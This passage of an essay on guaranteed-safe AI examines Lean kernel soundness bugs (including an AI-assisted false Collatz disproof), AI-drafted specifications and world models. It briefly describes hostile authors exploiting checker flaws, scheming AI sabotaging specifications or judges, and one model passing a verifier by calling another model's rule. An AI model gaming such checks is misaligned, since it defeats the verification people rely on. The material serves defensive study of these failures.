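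After all that, people still have to trust the logic, at least one kernel, comparator and its sandbox, and their own reading of the statement. A Lean proof covers only the theorem written in Lean, and an accompanying paper may contain something else. OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a mild example. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

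### When the checkers were wrong

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd, you will always reach 1. Mathematicians believe this is true, but the question had been open for nearly a century. Kumar's file had no placeholders, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, another proof checker, accepted it.

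The disproof was false. Lean's kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and the developers had a fix within an hour. Their postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains how the file also got past nanoda. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made the old version accept what the disproof had put there. The nanoda bug had been public for about a week. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of that bug.

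Comparator didn't help, since it relied on the same kernel. The official notice in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the bug could be exploited even through the recommended procedure. It tells anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda too.

A week earlier, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Comparator would have caught proofs that exploited it. The notes for an August release, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), list a dozen changes to the kernel, including the fixes for Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug. Five of them fixed definite soundness problems, and two of those problems would have let a false theorem through comparator unless the user also ran an independent kernel such as nanoda.

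In September the security firm Trail of Bits showed Lean displaying its blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This time the kernel was sound. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the fault was in a basic text-handling function outside the kernel, and that the firm found it while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

Lean isn't unusual in having had soundness bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written in response to the Collatz affair, points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had them too. But who might be looking for these bugs has changed. The usual argument for running several kernels, which the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* repeats, is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This is a very good argument about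 honest mistakes, because an honest author's error would have to hit flaws in both kernels by chance in the same proof.

A hostile author can study both kernels, find a flaw in each, and write a single proof that exploits both. The 0.01% in the power-grid example is a reasonable figure for accidents, but an adversary that already knows of a flaw can get a false proof accepted whenever it chooses. Current AI systems are evidently good at finding such flaws. In December 2025, before the bugs of summer 2026, Rute wrote that AI systems had only rarely exploited Lean's quirks to make a bad proof look good.

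The case for proof checking still holds, because a kernel flaw is a definite mistake in a small program and can be fixed permanently. Anyone who has kept the exported proof can also run it again on later kernels, where a proof that relied on a flaw since fixed will fail. People can't recheck an AI's advice this way, or a test that a scheming system once passed. But they may already have relied on the false proof by the time it fails. Kumar's file attracted attention because a disproof of the Collatz conjecture would be sensational. A false proof that some controller keeps a grid stable would look like thousands of others, and the controller might run for a year before anyone checked the proof again.

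Two newer kernels for Lean, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That would rule out the kind of error behind the Collatz disproof, if the compiler and hardware work correctly. But a proof that a checker is sound has to assume something stronger than the checker's own logic, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's can't prove its own consistency.

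### The large formalizations of 2026

Until recently this was mostly of theoretical interest for AI safety, because writing formal proofs took so much work. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> = *c*<sup>*n*</sup> has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995, in a 129-page paper that relied on a lot of earlier mathematics. Anthropic had expected the formal proof to take several years. Its agents finished in 11 days, with occasional high-level guidance from people, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude*. They proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them. The formal proof is 13 million lines long, over five times the size of Mathlib.

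The 11-day figure excludes earlier failed attempts, which contributed about 7% of the final proof's substantive lines. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026) adds that the first run with many agents stalled because they lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which. This history doesn't affect the proof's validity. Comparator confirmed that the theorem matched the version of Fermat's statement already in Mathlib.

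In November the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal version of the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebraic geometry. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that AI agents turned some 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean. Much of a reference work consists of definitions, and Lean's kernel, which checks the proofs, can't detect a wrong definition if the theorems about it can still be proved.

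In both cases people already had good reason to believe the theorems. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was a harder test because there was no earlier human proof to compare with. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on November 20, 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge acknowledged not having mastered the mathematics around the argument. Referees might have spent years on the proof if it had been an ordinary paper, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the day after its release.

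They could move that fast because nobody had to understand the proof first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 files and ran several checkers on the result. Nanoda took about 28 minutes and con-leche a little over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The proof used only the three standard axioms. The checkers worked from an inert export, as Mint reports, so hostile code in the original files couldn't affect them. Dozens of other people recompiled the proof without finding an error, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), so a fault in one machine is unlikely to explain the result.

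The theorem's statement required almost no trust in AI either. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, and comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Claude therefore supplied the proof but did not determine what counted as success. Plans for safe AI will seldom have this advantage, because few safety properties have a short formal statement that mathematicians agreed on before the AI started work.

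### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and chosen the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and the repository lists about 42% of the main results as having a formal proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

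A day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with catching the error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's explanation that an internal audit found it.

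Neither outlet reports whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs, but most likely they had no complete ones. Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal version of the broken argument. If a valid Lean proof of the same result had existed, OpenAI could have corrected the manuscript and kept the result.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%, but the true error rate could be much higher, because nobody could have read the whole collection in a day. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found that only one had a formal proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the unformalized ones to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

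OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it released solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean certificate. The computing for all ten cost roughly $2,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have released the verified manuscripts first in October too. Anyone who wants to use AI without trusting it needs an even stricter rule: rely only on results that have a formal proof. That rule would have excluded more than half of the October collection, including a lot of mathematics that is probably correct.

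### From theorems to software

Safety plans mostly need proofs about what a program will do when it runs. The kernel checks these just as it checks other proofs.

The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system core that keeps the other programs on a computer apart. ARIA uses it to show how much labor verification takes. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced the first full proof, written in Isabelle, that its C code does only what a more abstract specification allows. The proof was about 200,000 lines long. ARIA puts the work at 27 person-years, which is about 340 lines of verified code per person per year, or one and a half per working day.

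The seL4 proof also had a trusted base, which in 2009 included the compiler. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. The assumptions about hardware were harder to remove. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many processors that let one program read memory it shouldn't have been able to access. The seL4 developers had to add defenses on affected machines. Their proof contained no error, but it assumed a processor without this flaw.

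DARPA, a research agency of the US military, tested how well software with such proofs resists attack. In its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), which ran from 2012 to 2017, engineers rebuilt the software of several vehicles, including an unmanned Boeing helicopter called Little Bird, to run on top of seL4. A team of professional hackers then had six weeks to attack it. They started with control of the computer partition that ran the helicopter's camera, but failed to break out of it and reach the flight controls. As Kathleen Fisher and colleagues explain in *The HACMS program* (2017), the engineers had verified the parts that kept the rest contained, not everything on board. A plan that requires running unverified AI-written software could use the same approach.

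Tegmark and Omohundro go further and propose not running the AI at all. A neural network would learn a task, and a second process would work out what algorithm it had learned. AI would then rewrite that algorithm as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification. People would run the code instead of the network, so they wouldn't need to know what the network was "trying" to do.

Michaud and colleagues (2024), including Tegmark, tried the extraction step in *Opening the AI black box*. Their automated method turned small trained networks into working Python programs for 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks, such as adding binary numbers, but it produced no formal proofs. These tasks also have short, exact solutions, which may not exist for much of what large networks learn. For example, there might be no compact program to extract from a network that recognizes pedestrians in the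 rain, and it's hard to say what theorem we would need to prove about such a program.

When models write verified code directly, their success rate depends a lot on the programming language. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), again including Tegmark, gave language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. The three sets contained different problems, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Part of the gap also comes from the tools. In Dafny, an automatic solver does most of the proving, so the model has less to write. But anyone who chooses Dafny for its higher success rate also has to trust that solver, which is a far bigger program than Lean's kernel.

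*VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) tested AI models on 189 programming tasks in Lean and found that writing proofs was much harder for them than writing code. The best model wrote correct code for about 61% of the tasks, but on a single attempt it proved only 3.6% of its solutions correct. These results predate AI agents that produce millions of lines of formal proofs, so they probably understate current systems' abilities by a wide margin.

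AI agents have since built and verified whole programs, including a compression library written in Lean. In *who watches the watchers*, kirancodes (2026) tried to break this library and found bugs only in code the proofs did not cover. The most serious was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the ordinary code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reading files. A tiny malformed archive could trigger it. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can re-check the proof on another system, without relying on Lean's runtime. People who run verified software depend on the runtime whenever they use the software, even if, as in this case, the proofs do not cover it.

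## Checking specifications that AI drafted

Suppose an AI system drafts the specification "the output is in ascending order" for a program that is meant to sort a list of numbers. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can meet this specification by ignoring its input and returning an empty list, since nothing in an empty list is out of order. A proof checker would correctly accept a proof that this program meets the specification. The specification should also require every number to appear in the output exactly as many times as in the input.

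The power-grid controller's rule, which covers only frequency and line loads, has the same kind of gap. A controller could obey it by disconnecting every customer and leaving one generator spinning at 50 hertz. Adding a requirement that supply meet demand would not close the gap if the draft defines demand as the power that connected customers are using, because disconnected customers would then have no demand.

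No proof checker can catch this. Let *A* be the set of behaviors that a specification allows, and *I* the set of behaviors that people want. The specification is correct if *A* = *I*. It is too weak if *A* contains something outside *I*, as in both examples, and too strict if *I* contains something outside *A*. A proof can establish that everything a program does lies inside *A*, but it can't compare *A* with *I*, because *I* is in people's heads. If the programmer wrote *I* down in a formal language, that would be a second specification, which might also differ from what people want.

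Lahiri (2026) therefore concludes in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can settle whether a specification is correct. Even the user may not have decided yet what they want. In Lahiri's example, a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of the 2 or dropping the 2 altogether, and a person might not notice the difference until someone asks.

Making a safety rule too weak is usually more dangerous than making it too strict. People complain when an overly strict rule stops the system from doing something useful, but a rule that is too weak makes the proofs easier to complete, and nobody has a reason to check it.

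### Reading the draft

Only people know what they want, so they have to check the draft at some point, but they aren't very good at it. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labeled it "strong", but automated testing exposed a gap. An empty list satisfies it, as in the sorting example, because the specification doesn't require every shared element to appear in the result.

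*CLEVER* (2025) provides larger-scale evidence. It is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, each with a specification written by a person. An AI system drafts its own specification from the English description and gets credit only if it can prove that the two are equivalent. In the original tests, models completed at most one of the 161 problems from start to finish. This looked like strong evidence that AI couldn't write specifications.

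A year later, *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the benchmark and found that 80 of its 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. The benchmark's creators accepted every finding. The English descriptions of another 13 problems had more than one sensible reading. An agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a valid specification for 157 problems in a single guided attempt, but it could prove only 56 of its drafts equivalent to the official answers.

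The figure of 157 is less reliable than the 80, because the agents judged which drafts were valid and Sosso and colleagues only inspected the results. Still, AI drafts of small specifications have clearly improved a lot since the 2025 tests for *VERINA*, in which the best model wrote a specification that passed the checks for only about half of the tasks. On problems of this size, a plan that has people write specifications by hand may now get worse ones than a plan that has AI write them, as long as the AI is trying to help.

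### Translating it back into English

The engineer in the level-crossing example relied on an English summary from the AI that had written the rule. A better method is to have a different model translate the rule into English without being told what the rule was for, and then to compare that translation with the original request.

Amster and colleagues built a tool that checks formal specifications against the original requests. One model reads only the formal text and describes what it guarantees. A second model decides whether that description matches the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of an array. The formal version had one wrong index, and the first model described an array without its last element, which made the mistake obvious.

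Amster and colleagues tested the tool on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. They scored it by averaging the share of faithful texts it approved and the share of defective ones it flagged, so guessing would earn 50%. Showing one model both texts and asking whether they matched scored 80–84%, while the blind method scored 88–93%. The blind method probably did better because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the formula as describing sorting. When the translator was allowed to see the request, the scores fell by 0.8 to 3 percentage points.

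The advantage may disappear as judges improve. In a variant where the judge could also read the formal text, the method helped the weakest judge by up to 27 points but didn't help the strongest. On the Lean examples, it also flagged fewer of the defective texts (88%) than a simpler method that gave a single model a list of common mistakes (96%).

The benchmark's defects were also fairly mechanical, such as a negated statement or a changed number. Translating back compares the formal text with the written request, so it can't reveal something missing from both. If the grid operator's request never mentioned keeping customers connected, a specification that also left this out would still match the request when translated back.

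### Trying good and bad cases

People often find it easier to judge an example than a formula. A reviewer who can't read Lean can still say that sorting 3, 1, 2 should give 1, 2, 3 and not an empty list. A program can then check whether the specification accepts the first result and rejects the second. Lahiri recommends this kind of test partly because it works before anyone has written the software.

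The tests have to cover the inputs as well as the outputs. A specification normally has an input condition, which defines when the guarantee applies, and an output condition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every wrong one. But its input condition excluded every input the program needed to handle, so any program would satisfy it. A grid rule could fail the same way if its guarantee applied only while every sensor was working perfectly, which might never happen on a large grid.

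Nair and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol draft specifications for 350 Lean tasks from VERINA and CLEVER, using four setups. On the VERINA tasks, Lean accepted between 85% and 96% of the attempts as well formed, which shows only that their grammar was correct.

Reviewers rarely think of enough bad cases to test a specification, so researchers generate them by mutation. They make small changes to a correct program or its output and check whether the specification rejects the altered versions, called mutants. A specification that accepts many mutants is too weak. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on specifications that GPT-5 had written for Python programs. Of the specifications that never rejected correct code, only 39.5% rejected every mutant.

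Mutation testing depends on choosing the right mutants. Lahiri notes that they should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make, and nobody has a complete list of those. Mutation testing also does little to catch a specification that is precise about the wrong thing. Suppose a clinical trial is open to patients over 65, and a model writes "under 65". If testers build mutants by altering the model's rule, the rule can reject every mutant and still admit the wrong patients.

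*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows that a clean result can mislead. One model turned the entry criteria for clinical trials into a formal rule, and another wrote a program to match. In an early version, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. The program matched the rule at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents, and the mutation test caught every mutant. But neither result was evidence that the rule was faithful to the original document, because any mistake in the list would have gone into both the rule and the program.

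### Asking AI for counterexamples

AI can also search for unwanted behavior that a draft specification allows. Its findings are useful even to someone who doesn't trust it. If an AI system reports that the grid rule lets a controller disconnect every customer, the operator can confirm this in a minute. But if it searches for a week and reports nothing, that is evidence that the draft is sound only if the system was competent and really trying.

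The CLEVER audit is the best example so far. Sosso and colleagues asked the agents to support any claim that a specification was wrong with an argument or a counterexample, so that the benchmark's creators could judge each claim on its merits. An earlier automated search with random tests had flagged only 18 of the 161 problems.

Another approach is to ask people about cases where plausible interpretations give different answers. Lahiri and colleagues' TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, using TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it suggests that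 a few well-chosen questions can help people more than asking them to read the whole specification.

This exposes a misinterpretation only if at least one candidate doesn't share it. If every candidate makes the same mistake, they don't differ on that point, so the user never gets the question.

### Comparing independent drafts

The same problem limits the more ambitious check of having several models write the specification separately and seeing whether they agree. A solver can often prove that two formal drafts are equivalent, so comparing them requires little trust. It is less clear how much evidence their agreement provides that the specification is correct.

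Disagreements between models are common, and each one gives a human reviewer a specific place to look. In the main version of Maji's experiment, two models read 96 clinical-trial documents separately. One was told to follow the wording exactly and the other to work out what the doctors meant, so some disagreement was to be expected. Even when the same model did both readings, the results matched for only 59.3% of the documents that Maji could evaluate. The results from the strongest pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 mini, matched for 34.4%, and in 42.7% of cases they directly contradicted each other about some threshold.

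In one case the second model got its program to match by calling the first model's rule instead of working out its own. The verifier accepted this because the two matched. This kind of check requires keeping the drafts separate until both are finished.

Specification writers should also work without seeing the software. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were wrong and should have failed verification against a good specification. But models sometimes wrote specifications that were too weak to expose the bug, or that described what the buggy program did. More elaborate prompting didn't fully solve this.

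#### How far errors correlate

Separately written drafts can share errors for ordinary reasons. If a requirement contains a phrase that is easy to misread, most people will misread it, and so will most models. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programmers working independently wrote versions of the same program, and the versions often failed on the same inputs. Language models can also share errors because they learn from much of the same text and some descend from the same earlier model.

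Several recent studies measure the effect, though mostly on tasks other than writing specifications:

- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the average success rate from 88% to 91%. That is about 44% of the improvement they would have expected from independent errors, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model.
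- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to agree more when they are both wrong.

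The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the problem for specifications, because models choosing among only a few wrong answers will often pick the same one by chance, while there are endless ways to write a wrong specification. Dai and colleagues measured how often wrong specifications match. When two drafts from the same model were both wrong, they had exactly the same meaning 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on a harder set.

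Those rates are high enough to do damage. Suppose each draft has a 30% chance of being wrong, and two wrong drafts match a quarter of the time. About 4% of the pairs that agree will be wrong if the drafts go wrong independently, and nearly 10% if they always go wrong on the same tasks. Accepting only drafts that agree therefore cuts the error rate by a factor of three to seven, which is well worth having but far short of what a proof checker achieves. These figures also assume that the errors are honest mistakes, not sabotage.

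Voting can also favor a wrong specification when many drafts share the same error. One of Dai and colleagues' tasks was to return the position of the last number in a list that is smaller than the number before it, or −1 if there isn't one. Only 5 of 30 draft specifications were correct. The most common meaning, shared by 8 drafts, allowed −1 for every list, so a program that always returned −1 would have satisfied it.

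Their own method tries to keep drafts from sharing errors. For each task, it constructs two small formal languages with different building blocks, so that a model can't reuse the structure of its first draft when it writes the second. It accepts a specification only if a solver proves that drafts in the two languages are equivalent. They compared this with voting and with a round trip, in which a model translates a draft into English and back and keeps it only if the meaning stays the same. The figures below are averages over three model settings, and "correct" means that a draft accepted every known good output and rejected every buggy program in the tests.

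| Which drafts the method accepts | Correct on HumanEval+ | Correct on LiveCodeBench (harder) | LiveCodeBench tasks with an accepted draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every well-formed draft | 32% | 19% | Not reported |
| Drafts that survive a round trip | 49% | 28% | 52% |
| The most common meaning | 52% | 43% | 49% |
| Drafts that match across two languages | 60% | 57% | 9% |

The last column is perhaps the most informative. Only 13% of the harder tasks had a correct draft in the initial pool, yet voting accepted a draft for 49% of them, so it must have accepted a wrong specification for more than a third of the tasks. The two-language method mostly accepted nothing instead, as a safety check should. These were small, cheap models, and better ones would write correct drafts more often. But even the best method in the table accepted a wrong draft about four times in ten.

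Another remedy is to add a model that is told to use the reading the others neglected. *FCP* (2026) describes a gift card with a $500 limit and a $5 bonus on large deposits. The instructions required an error for any deposit that would take the card over the limit, but did not make clear whether the bonus counted. Two models that formalized the instructions separately both counted it, as did all three models that wrote the code. On the literal reading, which served as the correct answer, a deposit of $495.01 should go through, even though the bonus then takes the card over the limit. The instructions therefore conflicted, but the models had all resolved the conflict in the same way without flagging it, and the system certified three incorrect results. Adding the extra model exposed the conflict and sent the question back to whoever wrote the instructions. The drawback was that the system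 certified 18 of 24 cases instead of 21.

### When a proof counts as evidence of meaning

In one setting, translating textbook theorems into formal mathematics, a proof gives some evidence that the translation is faithful. Szegedy (2020) proposed in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* that AI could learn to formalize mathematics with very little human help. Dalrymple and colleagues' loop for training an AI prover follows the same idea. In the basic version of Szegedy's proposal, from a longer 2019 draft, the translator produces several candidates for each theorem and the prover tries to prove or refute each one. If the prover proves a candidate that isn't trivial, the system treats it as a correct translation and trains on it.

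Szegedy prefers a more indirect design, in which the translator predicts roughly where the correct translation should lie in a space of mathematical meanings. The system then explores proven theorems until it finds one nearby. Either way, the system keeps statements that are true and not trivial. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a translation to be useful in other proofs.

This makes sense because textbook theorems are nearly always true, and a careless change to a true theorem usually makes it false or trivial. If 20 of 100 translations are right, and the prover succeeds with 15 of those and 4 of the wrong ones, keeping only these 19 raises the share that are right from 20% to 79%.

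Filtering translations by whether they can be proved fails when mistranslations are easy to prove. If the prover had succeeded with 40 of the wrong translations, only 27% of the accepted ones would be correct, and the next round of training would make those mistakes more common. Szegedy lists this runaway feedback among the ways the loop could fail, and calls filtering the candidates one of the weakest points of the proposal. Requiring a translation to be useful removes many trivial statements, but it can miss a consistent error. A translator that always reads "from 1 to 10" as excluding 1 and 10 would produce slightly weaker theorems that still help prove one another.

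The loop works for textbook theorems because a theorem is supposed to be true whether or not anyone has formalized it, so failing to prove a translation counts against the translation. A safety rule, by contrast, is a demand on some program, and a proof shows only that the program meets it. Weaker rules are easier to meet, so a loop that rewarded provable safety rules would push the translator toward rules like "the output is in ascending order", and perhaps on to rules that any program satisfies. Szegedy described a related difficulty in 2019, which is that a system learning to program from English descriptions alone gets no signal about whether a program does what the description meant.

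The loop looks more plausible as a source of training data now than it did then. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that language models could perfectly translate 25.3% of a set of competition problems into formal specifications. *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) combined feedback from a theorem prover with the opinions of language-model judges. The judges can catch mistranslations that are provable, but the result then depends on the judges' competence and, if they might be scheming, on their intentions.

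### The gap between intention and specification

Critics of guaranteed-safe AI say that this makes little progress, because a formal specification can differ from what developers intended just as any other stated goal can. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the approach, lists this objection along with a broader one from Tom Dietterich, who argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world because that would require a perfect account of one's own uncertainty.

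One reply in the essay is that a safety rule needn't capture everything people value. It can forbid some states and leave the rest to a separate statement of the task. Sometimes engineers need only prove that a simple backup controller could always return the system to safety. For a grid, this requirement is much easier to write down than a full account of good management. But someone still has to define "safety", and a definition that covers only frequency and line loads would count the grid with no customers as safe.

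The more general reply is that a formal specification is at least explicit, so many people can read it, argue about it, propose changes and use AI to search for surprising consequences. The essay contrasts this with training a model on a written constitution, where it is much less clear how the text affects what the model does. It accepts that being open to audit doesn't close the gap by itself.

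CLEVER suggests that the fact that people can audit a specification is only weak evidence that it is right. Its specifications were explicit, public and short, and people had written and reviewed them, yet Sosso and colleagues found a year later that half were arguably wrong. A safety specification for a real grid would be far longer. Once the audit happened, though, it worked much as the essay would predict. The CLEVER team could check each error for themselves, and they are putting the corrections into the next release. Checking and correcting a goal that exists only in a neural network's weights would be much harder.

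The people who would suffer from a missing clause may be the best placed to notice it, but most of them won't read formal logic. If a proposed rule would cut a district's power every evening, residents could spot the problem immediately by looking at a simulated week under that rule. They would be judging a simulation, so this check depends on having a good model of the grid.

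## Checking world models that AI built

Residents who judge a safety rule by watching a simulated week depend on whoever built the simulation. In the power-grid audit, AI and engineers built it together. A proof checker can't be used to check whether the simulation resembles the real grid. Asking people what they want doesn't help either, because their preferences don't affect how a transformer behaves in a heatwave. Checking whether a world model is right requires comparing it with what actually happens.

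### How AI builds a world model

In the most common method, a language model writes a program that takes the current state of a system and an action, and returns the next state. The program then makes predictions without the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists the advantages: anyone can rerun the program and get the same result, and people can apply formal verification to it.

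WorldCoder, an early system of this kind, learned the puzzle game Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto targets (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024, *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*). GPT-4 drafted a Python program to model the game from a sample of recorded moves. The system ran the program on every move recorded so far, showed GPT-4 some of the moves the program got wrong, and prompted it to fix the program. WorldCoder had a usable model after 50 actions, which cost about $15. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn simple levels. But Sokoban dates from 1982, and GPT-4's training data probably included descriptions of it. WorldCoder also could only handle worlds with no randomness and nothing hidden from view.

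Tang and colleagues also designed WorldCoder to prefer optimistic programs. If two programs fit the recorded moves equally well but only one made the goal reachable, WorldCoder kept that one. This works well in a game because an optimistic player explores and soon discovers its mistakes. A model used for safety proofs must instead allow for the worse possibility when the data leave two open.

Later systems dealt with chance and hidden information. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) had an AI system explore a survival game once, with no goal or reward, and write many small laws about it. Each law applied under a set condition and gave probabilities for what would happen next, such as where a zombie would move. The system then gave more weight to laws that had predicted the recorded events well. The researchers tested the resulting model by mixing the true next state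 with impossible ones and checking how highly the model ranked the true one. It did better than a strong earlier system in 16 of 23 scenarios.

In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), Six, Panse and colleagues gave a language model ten recorded runs that showed only what the agent had seen, not the full state of the environment. Their method scores each candidate world model, which is a program, by simulating many possible hidden states and checking how well they account for the observations. The method performed about as well as a rival that could look up the hidden states afterwards. It did worse when they withheld information about what things in the environment meant, so the language model was evidently filling gaps in the data with what it already knew. This prior knowledge is why ten runs can be enough, but it also means that much of such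 a world model may never have been tested.

The main alternative is to train a neural network to propose many theories instead of writing one. Given some data *D*, Bayes' rule assigns each theory *T* a probability:

P(*T* | *D*) ∝ P(*T*) × P(*D* | *T*)

A theory is more probable if it was plausible to begin with and if it predicts the data well. There are far too many theories to calculate the probability of each one, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a network to sample theories with approximately the right probabilities. They expect the approximation to improve with more training.

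Suppose the grid operator draws 100 theories from such a network. A voltage dip in one district stays local in 70 of them and spreads in the other 30. The operator now knows that the data haven't settled the question, and can require a controller that is safe either way. A single trained simulator might have predicted a local dip with complete confidence. But the method reveals uncertainty only about possibilities that the network generates. If all 100 theories rule out the solar panels all switching off together, the operator will have no reason to doubt them.

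### Accurate models that fail in use

A world model can be tested by comparing its predictions with what happens, but *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) shows why a good average can mislead. In the paper's system, a language model writes code for a business's fixed rules and helps to draw a graph of which uncertain quantities affect which others. On a theme-park simulator, the code was right 94.5% of the time about whether an action was allowed, compared with 90.5% for an adapted version of WorldCoder.

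They also compared four versions of the graph on a simulated coffee shop. All four had about the same average prediction error, because one day in the shop is much like the next. But when a planning program used them to run the shop for 50 days, its final budget averaged about 9,950 with the full version and less than 1,000 with the worst. The full version included the fact that satisfied customers bring in more customers the same day, which made a large difference to the business.

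Planning requires knowing what will happen if someone acts differently. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. A safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility drops or a sensor degrades, and may not be able to work that out from a correlation. The grid operator has the same problem, because installing the new controller changes how the grid is run. Twenty years of records from a grid run by people may contain little evidence about a grid in which a neural network adjusts every battery every few seconds.

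*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) measured how much damage a missing rule can do. Language models from the GPT-5.4 family wrote the rules of games as code. To be accepted, a program had to reproduce every move in a sample of randomly played games. One game was a small version of chess with an added rule that the player with more pieces won if both generals were still alive after 100 moves. This rule decided 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players.

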